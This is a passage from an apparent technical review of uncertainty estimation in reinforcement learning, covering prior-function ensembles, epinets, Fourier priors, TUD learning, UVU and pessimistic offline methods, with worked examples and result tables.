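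The simplest case is estimating a single number from n noisy observations, with σ² = λ = 1. The table gives the variance across many repetitions of the full procedure, and of the procedure with one component missing.

| Observations | Prior and noise (correct) | Noise only | Prior only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The uncertainty comes from the prior when there is no data, and mostly from the added noise when there is plenty. Neural networks don't satisfy the assumptions behind this result, which Osband and colleagues offer only as a "sanity check".

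### Results on chains

Osband and colleagues tested the method on a version of Deep Sea with N rows and a small cost for each move towards the treasure. Random exploration needs about 2ᴺ episodes, or more than 10¹⁸ for N = 60. With 20 critics and prior functions, learning time grew roughly with N³. Ensembles without priors beat random exploration but did not scale to large grids. A variant that pulled each critic's weights towards their random starting values also did not scale, although it too gives exact posterior samples in the linear case.

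For each newly reached state, the priors need only make some critic overestimate the rewards beyond it by more than the penalty for going there. They don't have to suggest a good policy. On a pole-balancing task that gives a reward only when the pole is upright and the cart centred, only the agent with priors ever achieved a positive score. If the size of the prior, β, was too small, the agent ended up standing still, and if β was too large, the critics took much longer to unlearn their priors.

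*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) reports a similar pattern on a standard suite of small tasks. An ensemble whose members differed only in their starting weights behaved much like a single network. The only agents that consistently solved large Deep Sea grids were an ensemble with priors and an epinet, which needs less computation.

### Many critics in one network

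*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the epinet. An epistemic neural network f(x, z) takes an additional random input z, called the epistemic index. Each z selects one complete function, and the variation across z for a fixed x is the epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble of ten critics is the special case in which z is a whole number from 1 to 10. To explore, the agent draws one z at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end, just as bootstrapped DQN keeps one critic.

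Keeping z fixed lets the network represent what several outcomes have in common. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability on each try, and another always gives the same reward, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The prediction for a single try is the same for both. Over two tries, only the second action is certain to give the same reward twice, so trying it once reveals what it will always give. In the 2023 experiments with 1,000 actions, a method's performance had a correlation of 0.73 with its accuracy on joint predictions of several outcomes, and −0.01 with its accuracy on single predictions.

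An epinet adds a small network to an ordinary one. The small network takes z and the large network's last-layer features as input, and its output is the sum of a trainable part and a fixed prior. This takes far less compute than training many critics, but if the prior's only other input besides z is those features, it can't distinguish observations that the large network maps to the same features, a problem called feature collapse. For image classification, Osband and colleagues included small random networks in the prior that take the image itself as input, so the prior can differ between two images with the same features.

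### Priors made of waves

Most prior functions have been ordinary random networks with ReLU units. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that these can be too simple. In the regression test mentioned earlier, the training points lay in three tight clusters, and a ten-member ensemble with ReLU priors lost its uncertainty between them, just as the ensemble without priors did. The priors were nearly straight lines over the range of the test, so a trainable network that cancels one at two clusters probably also cancels it between them.

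They replaced the ReLU priors with sums of random cosine waves, known as random Fourier features:

g(x, z) = √(2/m) · Σ cos(ωᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The sum runs over m waves. Each index z has its own random frequencies ωᵢ and shifts bᵢ. If the frequencies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/ℓ, the prior has a variance of 1 everywhere, and its values at two inputs have the correlation

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

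The lengthscale ℓ is the distance over which the prior changes substantially. With ℓ = 1, the correlation k between the prior's values at two inputs is 0.61 when they are 1 apart and 0.01 when they are 3 apart. After observing one noise-free point, an ideal Bayesian estimate with this prior has a standard deviation of √(1 − k²). At a distance of 1 from that point, this is 0.80 with ℓ = 1 and 0.20 with ℓ = 5. The lengthscale therefore determines how far from the data an input must be before it counts as unfamiliar.

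With these priors, uncertainty in the clustered test rose with distance from the data. Diaz-Bone and colleagues then used eight standard regression datasets, each time removing the middle third of the data along one input. They measured how often a badly predicted point from the gap received higher uncertainty than a familiar point; random guessing would score 0.5. They also measured the correlation between uncertainty and prediction error.

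| Method | Detecting badly predicted points in the gap | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| ReLU priors | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Fourier priors, ℓ = 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |
| Fourier priors, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 |

Fourier priors were best at recognising unfamiliar inputs, but the ensemble without priors was best at ranking errors. This is likely because the prior-based estimates in this test never used the targets. A separate network learned only to cancel the prior at the training inputs, so the estimated uncertainty reflected where the data were but not how hard the function was to predict.

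### Choosing the lengthscale

The designer has to choose ℓ, and the available data don't determine the right value for inputs they don't include. Diaz-Bone and colleagues tried 1, 2.5, 5 and 7.5 in each environment and kept the value that led to the best exploration in preliminary runs. They chose 1 for Deep Sea, a two-dimensional maze and a robot arm, and 7.5 for a running robot and a four-legged robot in a maze. In the two-dimensional maze and on the running robot, the choice strongly affected how much the agent explored.

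Radji and Maillard (2026), in *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest making ℓ proportional to √d, where d is the effective number of input dimensions. Two random inputs with d independent coordinates of variance 1 have an average squared distance of 2d. With ℓ = 1 and d = 17, a pair at that distance has a correlation of about 0.00000004, so almost every new input looks completely unfamiliar. With ℓ = √d, the correlation is 0.37 for any d.

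The rule is a sensible starting point, but it isn't enough to choose the value. If every input counts, the rule gives 4.1 for the running robot, which has 17 inputs, and 5.2 for the robot arm, which has 27. Diaz-Bone and colleagues selected 7.5 for the running robot and 1 for the arm. The effective dimension may be lower than the number of inputs, but that alone would not explain the 7.5.

Radji and Maillard use Fourier features without a trainable network. They compute a score from the features with a formula much like the last-layer one described earlier, and reward the agent for visiting states with high scores. The features are fixed, so they can't collapse during training. Their overall length is also about the same for every input, so a new state can't score low just because its features are small. The bonus was competitive with RND and other methods on control, navigation and small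 game tasks, with 32 runs each.

They also bound the difference between this score and the exact one for the chosen kernel. The number of features needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to d. However, the proof assumes a regularisation term that grows with the number of samples, while the experiments start from a fixed value of 1. Even an exact score would only be as good as the kernel's assumption about which inputs are similar.

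### How the prior leaks into the targets

A prior that varies quickly preserves more uncertainty, but it also makes TD learning harder. With Q = f + g, where g is the prior, the TD error is

r + γ(f + g)(s′, a′) − (f + g)(s, a) = r̃ + γf(s′, a′) − f(s, a)

r̃ = r + γg(s′, a′) − g(s, a)

The trainable network f therefore learns as if the reward were r̃. If the real reward is 0, γ is 0.9, and the prior's output is 1.2 at the current step and −0.8 at the next, then r̃ = 0.9 × (−0.8) − 1.2 = −1.92.

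In principle, these extra rewards are harmless because, added up along an endless episode, they cancel in pairs and leave −g(s, a), which is what f must learn to cancel the prior. But f has to learn it through its own changing predictions, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues argue that the extra term acts as noise that TD learning then spreads. If the prior has variance 1 and its values at successive inputs have correlation k, the term has variance 1 + γ² − 2γk. With γ = 0.9, that is 0.05 for k = 0.98 and 1.81 for k = 0, so short lengthscales, which lower the correlation, produce much more noise.

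Their remedy, temporal uncertainty difference (TUD) learning, splits the trainable network into three:

Q(s, a, z) = b(s, a) + h(s, a, z) + c(s, a, z) + g(s, a, z)

Each part has its own loss:

- The base network b learns the mean value from rewards, with the ordinary TD loss (r + γb(s′, a′) − b(s, a))².
- The corrector c learns to cancel the prior on visited inputs, with the loss (c(s, a, z) + g(s, a, z))².
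- The residual network h carries back whatever the corrector has not cancelled at later steps, with the loss (γ(g + c + h)(s′, a′, z) − h(s, a, z))².

As usual in TD learning, the predictions for the next step come from slowly updated copies of the networks. The ordinary TD loss on the whole sum is at most three times the total of these separate losses. The ordinary loss also includes pairwise products of the three errors, which allow an error in one part to offset an error in another. TUD learning drops these products. With sufficiently flexible networks and fixed targets, the best solution for the split loss is also the best for the ordinary one.

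In the corridor, suppose the uncancelled prior for the untried lever is 5 for one index and −5 for another, and the corrector has cancelled it everywhere else. With γ = 0.9, h learns 4.5 and −4.5 for the second room, then 4.05 and −4.05 for the first. The standard deviations across the two indices are 5, 4.5 and 4.05, which are correct only because the example gives the prior the right size. If the uncancelled values were 1 and −1, the standard deviations would be 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and walking the corridor more would not correct them.

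Splitting the network has another drawback. Osband and colleagues had argued that the critic's uncertainty follows the features that matter for the task, because the same network fits the rewards and cancels the prior. In TUD learning, rewards affect only the base network. The uncertainty therefore measures how unfamiliar the states ahead are, and it can be close to zero in a well-visited state even if the base network predicts that state's value badly.

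### Cartpole and the running robot

To test TUD learning, Diaz-Bone and colleagues froze a partly trained policy for a cart that swings up a pole and trained only the critics for two million steps. They then took six configurations of the cart and pole and varied the pole's speed in each, so that the states ranged from common to extreme. They estimated each state's true value by running the policy from it 16 times. They counted the third of states closest to the policy's usual experience as familiar and the furthest third as OOD.

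TUD learning separated OOD states from familiar ones better than ordinary TD learning with the same priors, at every lengthscale from 0.5 to 10. Its uncertainty also correlated better with the actual value error. With ordinary TD learning, uncertainty was fairly uniform across the plotted states, whether or not the policy often visited them. On the running robot, TUD learning was better on both measures only at lengthscales of 2.5 and above, and ordinary TD learning greatly overestimated values at short lengthscales, as expected from the noise argument.

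These tests measure the critic's error directly, which exploration scores don't. But each setting had only three runs, and both methods trained critics with priors, so the tests don't show how either compares with a plain ensemble. Both methods predicted values poorly in parts of the out-of-distribution region, where the true value could be more than one predicted standard deviation from the prediction.

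### Soft resets and exploration

Diaz-Bone and colleagues built these parts into an exploration agent called DEVOTE. It propagates the absolute value of the uncancelled prior, |c + g|, backward instead of the signed value, because the agent explored better that way. Absolute values can't cancel each other when an action may lead to several states, so the result is closer to a sum of novelty bonuses than to a standard deviation. Diaz-Bone and colleagues point out that RND's bonus is also an uncancelled remainder.

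As the agent explores, the corrector cancels the prior in new places, so the targets of the residual network and the exploring actor keep changing. Networks trained on changing targets can gradually stop adapting, which researchers call loss of plasticity. DEVOTE counters it with soft resets, which periodically mix the weights with fresh random ones:

θ ← (1 − λ)θ + λθ₀

Here λ is the strength of the reset, and the base network is not reset. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, an agent without resets stayed in the part it had already explored, while one with λ = 0.5 went on into the other arm. Without resets, the share of nearly inactive units grew. But inactive units do not fully explain the poor exploration, since a moderate reset strength almost eliminated them and the agent still explored too little.

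Resets work better for exploration than for caution. With λ = 0.5, half of each weight in the residual network is random immediately after a reset, so an agent that used the uncertainty estimate to avoid danger would have to wait for the network to recover.

Without rewards, DEVOTE covered more of a spiral maze and of the running robot's range of speeds than four other agents, and matched the best of them on a 50-by-50 Deep Sea grid. It also earned the most reward on two tasks where a four-legged robot had to find a way around a wall and a robot arm had to carry a cube to an unknown place. Each result is an average of five runs. Removing the Fourier priors, TUD learning or the resets reduced coverage in both the spiral maze and the running task. The type of prior mattered less on Deep Sea, where every position has its own input.

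An ensemble with ReLU priors did well in the spiral maze but gained little on Deep Sea, the kind of task where Osband and colleagues had their clearest success. The setups differ too much for these results to contradict each other. The methods compared with DEVOTE had 500,000 steps, or 10,000 episodes at this depth, while Osband and colleagues allowed up to 500,000 episodes and used a different base algorithm.

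### Distance between images

All of DEVOTE's tests use compact descriptions of the state, such as positions and speeds. A Fourier prior on raw images would have the same problem with pixel distances described earlier. Suppose a game screen has 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. If a white ball of four pixels moves to a new place on a black background, eight pixels change by 1, which is a distance of √8, or about 2.8. If the whole screen becomes brighter by 0.1, the distance is 8.4. The prior would treat the harmless change in brightness as more novel than the ball's movement.

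A different lengthscale would not reverse that order. If ℓ is the square root of the number of input dimensions, √7056 = 84, the ideal standard deviation after seeing the original screen once is 0.03 for the moved ball and 0.10 for the brighter screen, so neither looks very new. Applying the prior to learned features would give more meaningful distances, but feature collapse could then make a screen with a new object look familiar.

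Random networks can still be useful with images. Osband and colleagues added a prior network to an agent that played Montezuma's Revenge from pixels, and it clearly changed how the agent explored, though they ran each setting only three times. Diaz-Bone and colleagues leave images to future work, as do Radji and Maillard.

### Caution in simulated traffic

Most of this evidence comes from exploration, where a badly scaled estimate can still lead the agent somewhere new. In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) instead used prior functions to make an agent cautious. They trained ten critics to drive a simulated truck on a one-way motorway and measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the predictions divided by their mean. In ordinary traffic this ratio settled at about 0.01, so they ruled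 out any action with a ratio above 0.02 and made the truck brake hard if no action remained.

Oncoming vehicles, which never appeared in training, pushed the ratio above 0.2. When a stopped car came within sensor range, the truck braked in time, while a standard agent without an uncertainty estimate braked too late and crashed. The margin was much narrower when a car approached from behind at 55 metres per second, compared with at most 35 in training. The ratio was just over 0.025 for changing lanes in front of it and about 0.015 for staying in lane while braking gently.

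*Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (2020) applies the same method to crossing traffic. As the other cars' speeds rose beyond the training range, the agent fell back on braking more often and avoided most collisions. This fallback rule also removed the few collisions in ordinary traffic. The paper attributes those collisions to rare situations where the trainable networks had seen too little data to cancel their priors.

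Neither study compares the method with an ensemble without priors, so the good results may not be due to the prior functions. Dividing by the mean also complicates the result at intersections, where a success is worth 1 and a collision −1. As a crash becomes likely, the predicted value can pass through zero, which makes the ratio large even if the critics disagree no more than before.

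## Can one network reproduce the uncertainty of a whole ensemble?

Ensembles can capture value uncertainty, but training dozens of critics takes a lot of compute. RND trains only one network, but its score covers a single step. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede et al., 2025) proposes UVU, which aims to match an ensemble's value uncertainty using about as much compute as RND. Like RND, it compares a trained network with a fixed random one, but it trains the network by TD learning, so the comparison also reflects uncertainty about later steps.

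### A made-up reward with a known answer

UVU starts with a fixed random network g, whose inputs are a state, an action and a code z for the policy under evaluation. It treats g as the correct Q-function of an invented task. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the reward that this task must have:

r_g = g(s, a, z) − γ · g(s′, a′, z)

Here a′ is the action that policy z takes in the next state. A second network, u, starts from different random weights and learns the value of this reward by TD learning, with the target

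r_g + γ · u(s′, a′, z)

The uncertainty estimate is half the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, ½(u − g)². If the data determine the value of the invented reward, u has to converge to g, because g is the only solution. Otherwise, u can fit every target perfectly and still differ from g.

UVU doesn't use the agent's real rewards, so it runs beside an ordinary critic that learns the values the agent acts on. Apart from its sign, r_g is the extra reward that a prior function adds to TD learning. Diaz-Bone and colleagues treated it as noise to keep away from the critic. UVU also keeps it out of the ordinary critic's training, but u still has to learn from it, so a rapidly varying g should make u harder to train.

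Subtracting g from both sides of the training equation shows how the estimate spreads. In a deterministic environment, once u fits its targets,

u(s, a, z) − g(s, a, z) = γ · [u(s′, a′, z) − g(s′, a′, z)]

An error at one step therefore reappears at the step before it, multiplied by γ.

### A chain with one untried action

Zanger and colleagues illustrate the method with a chain of states and two actions, a and b. The agent that collected the data always took a. Suppose the chain has three states, the episode ends after the third, and γ is 0.7, as in their illustration. Both u and g are tables of random numbers, and u starts at −1 for action b in the third state.

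| State and action | g | u, if the policy always takes a | u, if the policy takes b in the third state | UVU estimate for the policy that takes b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, a | 2 | 2 | −0.45 | 3.0 |
| Second, a | −1 | −1 | −4.5 | 6.1 |
| Third, a | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Third, b | 4 | −1 (untrained) | −1 (untrained) | 12.5 |

If the policy always takes a, the data cover every action it takes. Nothing follows the third state, so the invented reward there is 3 and u learns 3. The reward in the second state is −1 − 0.7 × 3 = −3.1, so the target for u is −3.1 + 0.7 × 3 = −1. In the same way, u learns 2 in the first state, so it matches g in every state the policy visits.

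If the policy instead takes b in the third state, the reward in the second state becomes −1 − 0.7 × 4 = −3.8. No recorded step trains u on b, so its output for b stays at −1, and the target in the second state is −3.8 + 0.7 × (−1) = −4.5. This target differs from g by −3.5, which is 0.7 times the difference of −5 at the untried action b. In the first state the difference is −2.45. Both earlier states now have an error, although the agent's data on them have not changed.

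RND's error would be zero in the earlier states under both policies, and only b itself would look new.

One remedy is to train another critic that treats RND's scores as rewards and adds them up over later steps. When Zanger and colleagues tried this on the chain with neural networks, the critic's estimates were unreliable because only recorded steps give it a reward, and b is not among them. Adding the RND score of the current state and action to the critic's output fixed this, because b then received a high estimate that TD learning could carry back to earlier steps. UVU doesn't need this addition because u and g already differ at b.

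Because z is an input, one UVU model can evaluate many policies. On a longer chain, Zanger and colleagues compared a UVU model with 128 outputs to an ensemble of 128 critics, using policies that take b with probability 1 − z at each step. In both, uncertainty was highest early in the chain, and low near its end and for policies that rarely take b. From an early state, a policy has more chances to take b, the untried action. If it takes b with 10% probability at each step, it has an 88% chance of taking b at least once in 20 steps, but only a 19% chance in two.

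### Why the error equals an ensemble's variance

In the three-state chain, suppose the starting values in all the tables are independent, each with a variance of 1. An ensemble of critics never learns about b, so its predictions there keep a variance of 1. TD learning passes this variance back as 0.49 in the second state and 0.24 in the first. In UVU, the difference between u and g at b has a variance of 2, because both starting values are random. Half the expected square of this difference is therefore 1, and the expected estimates in the earlier states are also 0.49 and 0.24.

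Zanger and colleagues prove the same equality for infinitely wide neural networks. Let X contain the recorded state-action pairs, X′ the pairs that follow them, R the rewards and Q₀ a critic's outputs before training. (If the critic evaluates several policies, each pair also includes z.) Because the neural tangent kernel Θ of such a network stays constant during training, the TD errors on the data change at a rate proportional to −D times their current values, where

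D = Θ(X, X) − γ · Θ(X′, X)

If D is positive definite, the TD errors shrink to zero. Adding up all the changes along the way gives the trained critic's prediction for any input x:

Q(x) = Q₀(x) − Θ(x, X) · D⁻¹ · (Q₀(X) − γQ₀(X′) − R)

When γ = 0, this is the formula for ordinary training on fixed targets. The rewards move every critic in the ensemble by the same amount, so the critics differ only because of their initial outputs.

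The proof then applies this formula to u and puts the invented reward, g(X) − γg(X′), in place of R. Writing e for u − g and e₀ for its value before training, the result is

e(x) = e₀(x) − Θ(x, X) · D⁻¹ · (e₀(X) − γe₀(X′))

A critic's deviation from the ensemble's average follows the same equation, except that UVU's e₀ combines two independent random networks and so has twice the variance. Half of UVU's expected squared error therefore equals the variance of an infinite ensemble.

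This equality holds on average over random initialisations. In any single run, u may start close to g at the untried action, making the estimate close to zero. If the difference is normally distributed, as the theorem implies, a single pair of outputs gives less than 1% of the correct variance about 8% of the time. UVU therefore gives u and g many outputs each, which share their earlier layers, and averages the squared errors. Zanger and colleagues prove that, at infinite width, M pairs of outputs estimate the variance as accurately as an ensemble of M + 1 critics. The typical relative error is √(2/M), which is 100% for three critics (M = 2), 24% for 35 critics (M = 34) and 6% for 512 pairs of outputs.

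### Conditions for the equality

D must be positive definite, which is a stronger requirement than in ordinary regression. Suppose the data contain a single step, and the kernel is 1 between the current input and itself and 1.2 between the current input and the next. With γ = 0.9, D is 1 − 0.9 × 1.2 = −0.08. Each update that raises the current prediction by 1 raises its target by 1.08, so the gap between them grows and the values diverge. Zanger and colleagues argue that this instability comes from TD learning itself, not from the infinite-width theory. In their experiments, they normalise the network's internal signals, which makes instability less likely.

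The proof also assumes a fixed dataset, a fixed policy, training on all the data at once in infinitely small steps, and next-step predictions that come from the network being trained. Most practical agents take those predictions from a slowly updated copy instead. Of these assumptions, only the fixed dataset holds in the experiments. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) later derderives a closed-form solution for TD learning with data batches and targets that change over time. In tests in a deterministic grid environment, an exploration strategy based on the theory needed fewer samples to learn. The analysis still relies on the tangent kernel to describe very large networks.

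Even where the equality is exact, UVU is only as reliable as the ensemble. If the network treats action b in the third state exactly like action a, training on a also makes u match g at b. The error then disappears there and in both earlier states. An ensemble would fail in the same way, since all its critics would give b the value they had learned for a.

The theorem also applies to networks that may be poor models of practical ones. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that very wide critics with the scaling it assumes lost the expected pattern of disagreement. The ensemble itself may therefore give poor estimates in the setting where the equality holds.

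At practical widths, UVU and an ensemble can also differ. An ensemble's critics learn features that help predict real rewards, while u learns features that help predict a random function. A small key that opens a door may therefore strongly affect the critics' features but barely affect u's. The outputs of an infinitely wide network are independent even if they share every earlier layer, but in a practical network, feature collapse in the shared layers affects all the outputs together. Multi-head ensembles, which share layers this way, failed with most settings in the robot mazes described earlier.

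### Rejecting tasks in a gridworld

Zanger and colleagues tested UVU in GoToDoor, a small gridworld with a door in each of its four walls. The agent receives one of six colours as its task. It earns a reward of 1 each time it opens the door of that colour, then reappears at a random position. Each episode lasts 50 steps. The agent observes 35 numbers that give its position and direction and the positions and colours of the doors.

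The offline data came from an agent that followed its learned policy when the target door was in the south or west wall, and a fixed random network when it was in the north or east wall. The data therefore include most combinations of grid and task, but good behaviour for only some of them. An offline agent that tries to improve on the poor behaviour will choose actions the data don't cover.

At the start of each test episode, the agent had to reject four of the six colours and then received one of the remaining two as its task. If the four doors have different colours, two of the tasks are impossible and two have poor data, so an ideal agent rejects those four. Each agent rejected the colours for which its first chosen action had the highest uncertainty, except for a baseline that rejected colours at random. The ensembles used prior functions and separate targets. The table gives average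 returns for three of the six maximum grid sizes.

| Method | Size 5 | Size 7 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rejection | 5.50 | 4.58 | 3.39 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 6.61 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 8.49 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 8.75 | 6.53 |
| RND | 3.94 | 2.66 | 2.25 |
| RND with the current score added to the critic | 10.41 | 8.12 | 5.64 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 8.73 | 6.72 |

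UVU performed about as well as the ensemble of 35 up to size 7 and slightly better at sizes 8 and 9, where the 90% confidence intervals don't overlap. Its average was also higher at size 10, but the intervals overlap there. RND without the added score did worse than random rejection at every size. The failure seen on the chain is a likely reason, because if untried actions receive low estimates, the agent keeps the tasks it should reject.

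In UVU, u and g each had 512 outputs, and the critic was a separate network. By a rough count from the layer sizes, UVU trained about 2.7 million weights, compared with 28 million for 35 critics. Most of u's weights are in its large output layer. Zanger and colleagues also report that UVU took substantially less time to train than the ensembles, whose members they trained in parallel.

The experiment is good evidence that UVU can rank tasks by how well the data support them. It is weaker evidence about the size of the estimates, because multiplying them all by ten would leave the rejections unchanged. The experiment also lacked a baseline that rejected the tasks with the lowest predicted values, which would have shown how much the uncertainty added to an ordinary critic. The scores come from the best policy found during 100,000 training steps, and the researchers tuned the settings on the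 largest grid. An offline agent that can't try its policies in the environment couldn't choose its policy or tune its settings this way.

Zanger and colleagues also varied network width from 64 to 2,048 units. UVU's returns changed with width in much the same way as those of the ensembles and the ordinary critic, which suggests that UVU doesn't need unusually wide networks. But wider networks also learn better policies, so returns alone don't show how closely UVU's estimates matched the ensemble's variance.

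UVU also needs a useful code for each policy. In GoToDoor the colour of the door serves as the code, but the method doesn't provide a way to find varied policies or encode them. An exploring agent whose policy keeps changing would have to update u continually, and the theorem does not cover that case.

### Single networks for one-step uncertainty

Zanger's dissertation contains two other ways to get an ensemble's variance from one network. Both apply to ordinary training on fixed targets, so in reinforcement learning they measure local uncertainty.

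Contextual similarity distillation trains a network to predict similarities between inputs. If the initial outputs of an ensemble vary in line with the tangent kernel, its variance at a new input x is

Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X) · Θ(X, X)⁻¹ · Θ(X, x)

The term after the minus sign is what a wide network would predict at x if it started from an output of zero and was trained on the familiar inputs X, with each input's similarity to x as its target. Suppose there is one familiar input, and its similarity to x is 0.9. The network learns to output 0.9 at that input, so it predicts 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 at x. The variance is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, the same as the ensemble formula gave earlier.

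Training a new network for every x would be far too slow, so the method gives x to a single network as an additional input, called the context, and trains it on many contexts. The network can then estimate the variance for a context it hasn't seen, but the accuracy of that estimate again depends on how the network generalises.

The other method is a modified form of RND. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, at infinite width, the expected squared error of ordinary RND equals an ensemble's variance, up to the same factor of a half as in UVU. The ensemble's variance generally differs from the Bayesian variance, because the covariance of a network's initial outputs matches only the part of the tangent kernel that comes from the last layer.

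The dissertation's remedy, Bayesian RND, supplies the missing part through the fixed target. This target is the sum of the gradients of the trainable network's initial output with respect to the weights in all the earlier layers, each multiplied by a random number. With this target, the initial error has the covariance of the full tangent kernel, and the error after training has exactly the Bayesian variance. Each output's error is a random draw from the Bayesian distribution around the average prediction. An agent could add one of these errors to its prediction and act on the result, much as bootstrapped DQN follows one of its critics.

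### Upper confidence bounds under TD learning

Wu, van der Vaart and colleagues (2026) prove in *An NTK Theory Approach to UCB Estimation in Semi-gradient TD Learning* that no similar correction exists for value functions trained with the usual form of TD learning. This form is called semi-gradient because each update treats the target as a constant, even though the target contains the network's own prediction.

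A single recorded step is enough to show the mismatch. Suppose the initial outputs vary in line with the tangent kernel, which removes the mismatch in ordinary training. They have a variance of 1 at both the current input and the next, and the similarity between the two inputs is c. After TD training, the variance across critics at the next input is

(1 − c²) / (1 − γc)²

Bayesian inference treats the recorded step as an exact equation linking two unknown values, Q(x) = r + γQ(x′). The variance of the next value is then

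(1 − c²) / (1 + γ² − 2γc)

With c = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, the standard deviation of the next value is 2.29 across the critics and 1 under Bayesian inference. Training on the recorded step has more than doubled the critics' initial disagreement about this value. Raising the current prediction by 1 also raises its target by 0.81, so closing an initial gap of 1 between them requires raising the prediction by 1/0.19, or about 5.3. These large corrections amplify the random differences between critics. UVU's expected estimate matches the variance of critics trained this way, so it is also too high here by the Bayesian standard.

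For a single step, the TD variance is never below the Bayesian variance, so the mismatch matters more to a cautious agent than to an explorer. The example also shows that disagreement between critics can reflect both how much data they have and how TD learning amplifies their initial differences.

Wu and colleagues therefore derive an upper confidence bound on the value function directly, rather than trying to recover the Bayesian variance. They extend the tangent-kernel theory to TD learning with regularisation and show that a neural network can estimate the bound. An exploring agent can then choose the action with the highest estimated bound without training an ensemble. For an action the agent has never tried, the estimate still depends on how the network generalises.

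## Does it help to train the estimator on made-up unfamiliar inputs?

Most of the methods so far train only on inputs in the data, so their estimates elsewhere depend on how the network generalises. A more direct approach is to generate unfamiliar inputs and train on them too. These inputs usually have no observed reward or next state, so the designer has to choose a target for them, typically one that keeps the uncertainty high or the predicted value low.

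### Holding the uncertainty network up

Likmeta, Sacco and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein Actor-Critic*, use a critic that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the value of each state and action. The agent maximises the resulting upper confidence bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, values lie between 0 and 100, and σ starts everywhere at 100/√12, or about 28.9, the standard deviation of a uniform distribution over that range. Each recorded step then gives two targets:

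μ(s, a) → r + γ · μ(s′, a′)

σ(s, a) → γ · σ(s′, a′)

The second target contains no local uncertainty, so training only shrinks σ. The network can learn many curves that fit the lower targets on recorded inputs, and Likmeta and colleagues illustrate how some of these stay high at untried actions while others fall everywhere.

Their remedy is to save a copy of the uncertainty network from time to time, σ_old, and to draw states and actions uniformly from the whole input space. The loss gains the term

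λ · E[(σ(s, a) − σ_old(s, a))²]

which holds the network near its earlier outputs on those samples. A second setting, ρ, is the number of made-up samples per recorded one.

Likmeta and colleagues tested this on a control task where the agent starts near either end of a line and has to reach the centre without using large actions. The state and the action are single numbers, so σ can be plotted for every possible input. With the extra term, σ was almost exactly the inverse of the agent's visits, low where it had often been and high elsewhere, while without the term σ did not reflect where the agent had been. The comparison was by eye, between two trained agents, and visits are only a rough guide to value uncertainty. In this and another one-dimensional task, agents also explored more of the space as λ or ρ increased, over five runs per setting.

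Training keeps replacing σ_old with a newer copy of the network, so the term may only slow the decline. Suppose a network can only output the same number for every input. It currently outputs 10, the target on the recorded data is 1, and λ is 0.6. The best compromise is (1 + 0.6 × 10) / 1.6 ≈ 4.4. Once that network is saved as σ_old, the best compromise falls to 2.3, and after the next save it falls to 1.5. The estimate stays high on unfamiliar inputs only if the network can tell them apart from the recorded ones.

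### Coverage in high dimensions

Uniform samples cover the line task easily. If each input is divided into ten intervals, the task has 100 cells. The simulated running robot has 17 numbers for its state and 6 for its action, so the same division gives 10²³ cells. With the settings Likmeta and colleagues chose for their mazes, a million training updates would draw about 154 million made-up samples. The network generalises between cells, so it doesn't need a sample in every one, but the estimate in the empty cells then depends again on how it generalises.

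The problem is worse with images. If every pixel of an 84-by-84 screen gets a random brightness between 0 and 1, the result looks like television static, and its average brightness is almost always between 0.49 and 0.51. A network could learn to output high uncertainty for static and low uncertainty for anything that resembles a game screen, including a screen with a new object on it. The extra term would then be close to zero, but the uncertainty estimates would be no better on unfamiliar game screens.

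Many of the samples are also impossible states, such as a robot with its leg through the floor. Likmeta and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, since the samples only have to control how smoothly the network's output varies. Their argument is reasonable when the samples are dense enough to surround the data. When states have many dimensions, however, a network can learn to recognise impossible states without learning anything about the possible ones missing from the data.

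The larger experiments by Likmeta and colleagues don't establish how reliable the estimate is on unfamiliar inputs. In the hardest of four two-dimensional mazes, Wasserstein Actor-Critic reached the goal and two other actor-critic agents never did, but the agents differed in more than the extra term. On three standard walking, running and hopping tasks, it did better than the stronger of those agents on one, worse on another and about the same on the third. They attribute these mixed results to how little exploration the tasks need.

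### Sampling the policy's own actions

An offline agent doesn't need good estimates for every conceivable input. During training, it mainly needs them for the actions its own policy might choose, since these enter the TD targets. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore take states from the dataset and draw ten actions from the current policy in each. Their method, PBRL, has ten critics with separate targets. For a drawn action, critic k has the target

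Qₖ(s, a) − β · U(s, a)

where U is the standard deviation of the critics' predictions. If three critics predict 8, 10 and 12 and β is 1, the targets are 6.37, 8.37 and 10.37. A floor of zero on these targets steadies early training. Bai and colleagues start with β at 5, when the critics are still unreliable, and reduce it to 0.2.

PBRL performed poorly without the made-up samples, and even two made-up actions per state improved its performance. Bai and colleagues also tried replacing the samples with a penalty on large weights, a limit on how sharply the last layers can respond to their inputs, and low initial predictions. None of these gave reasonable results. On 15 walking, running and hopping datasets, PBRL averaged 74.4 and CQL 67.4, over five runs each. Adding a fixed prior function to each critic raised PBRL's average to 76.7.

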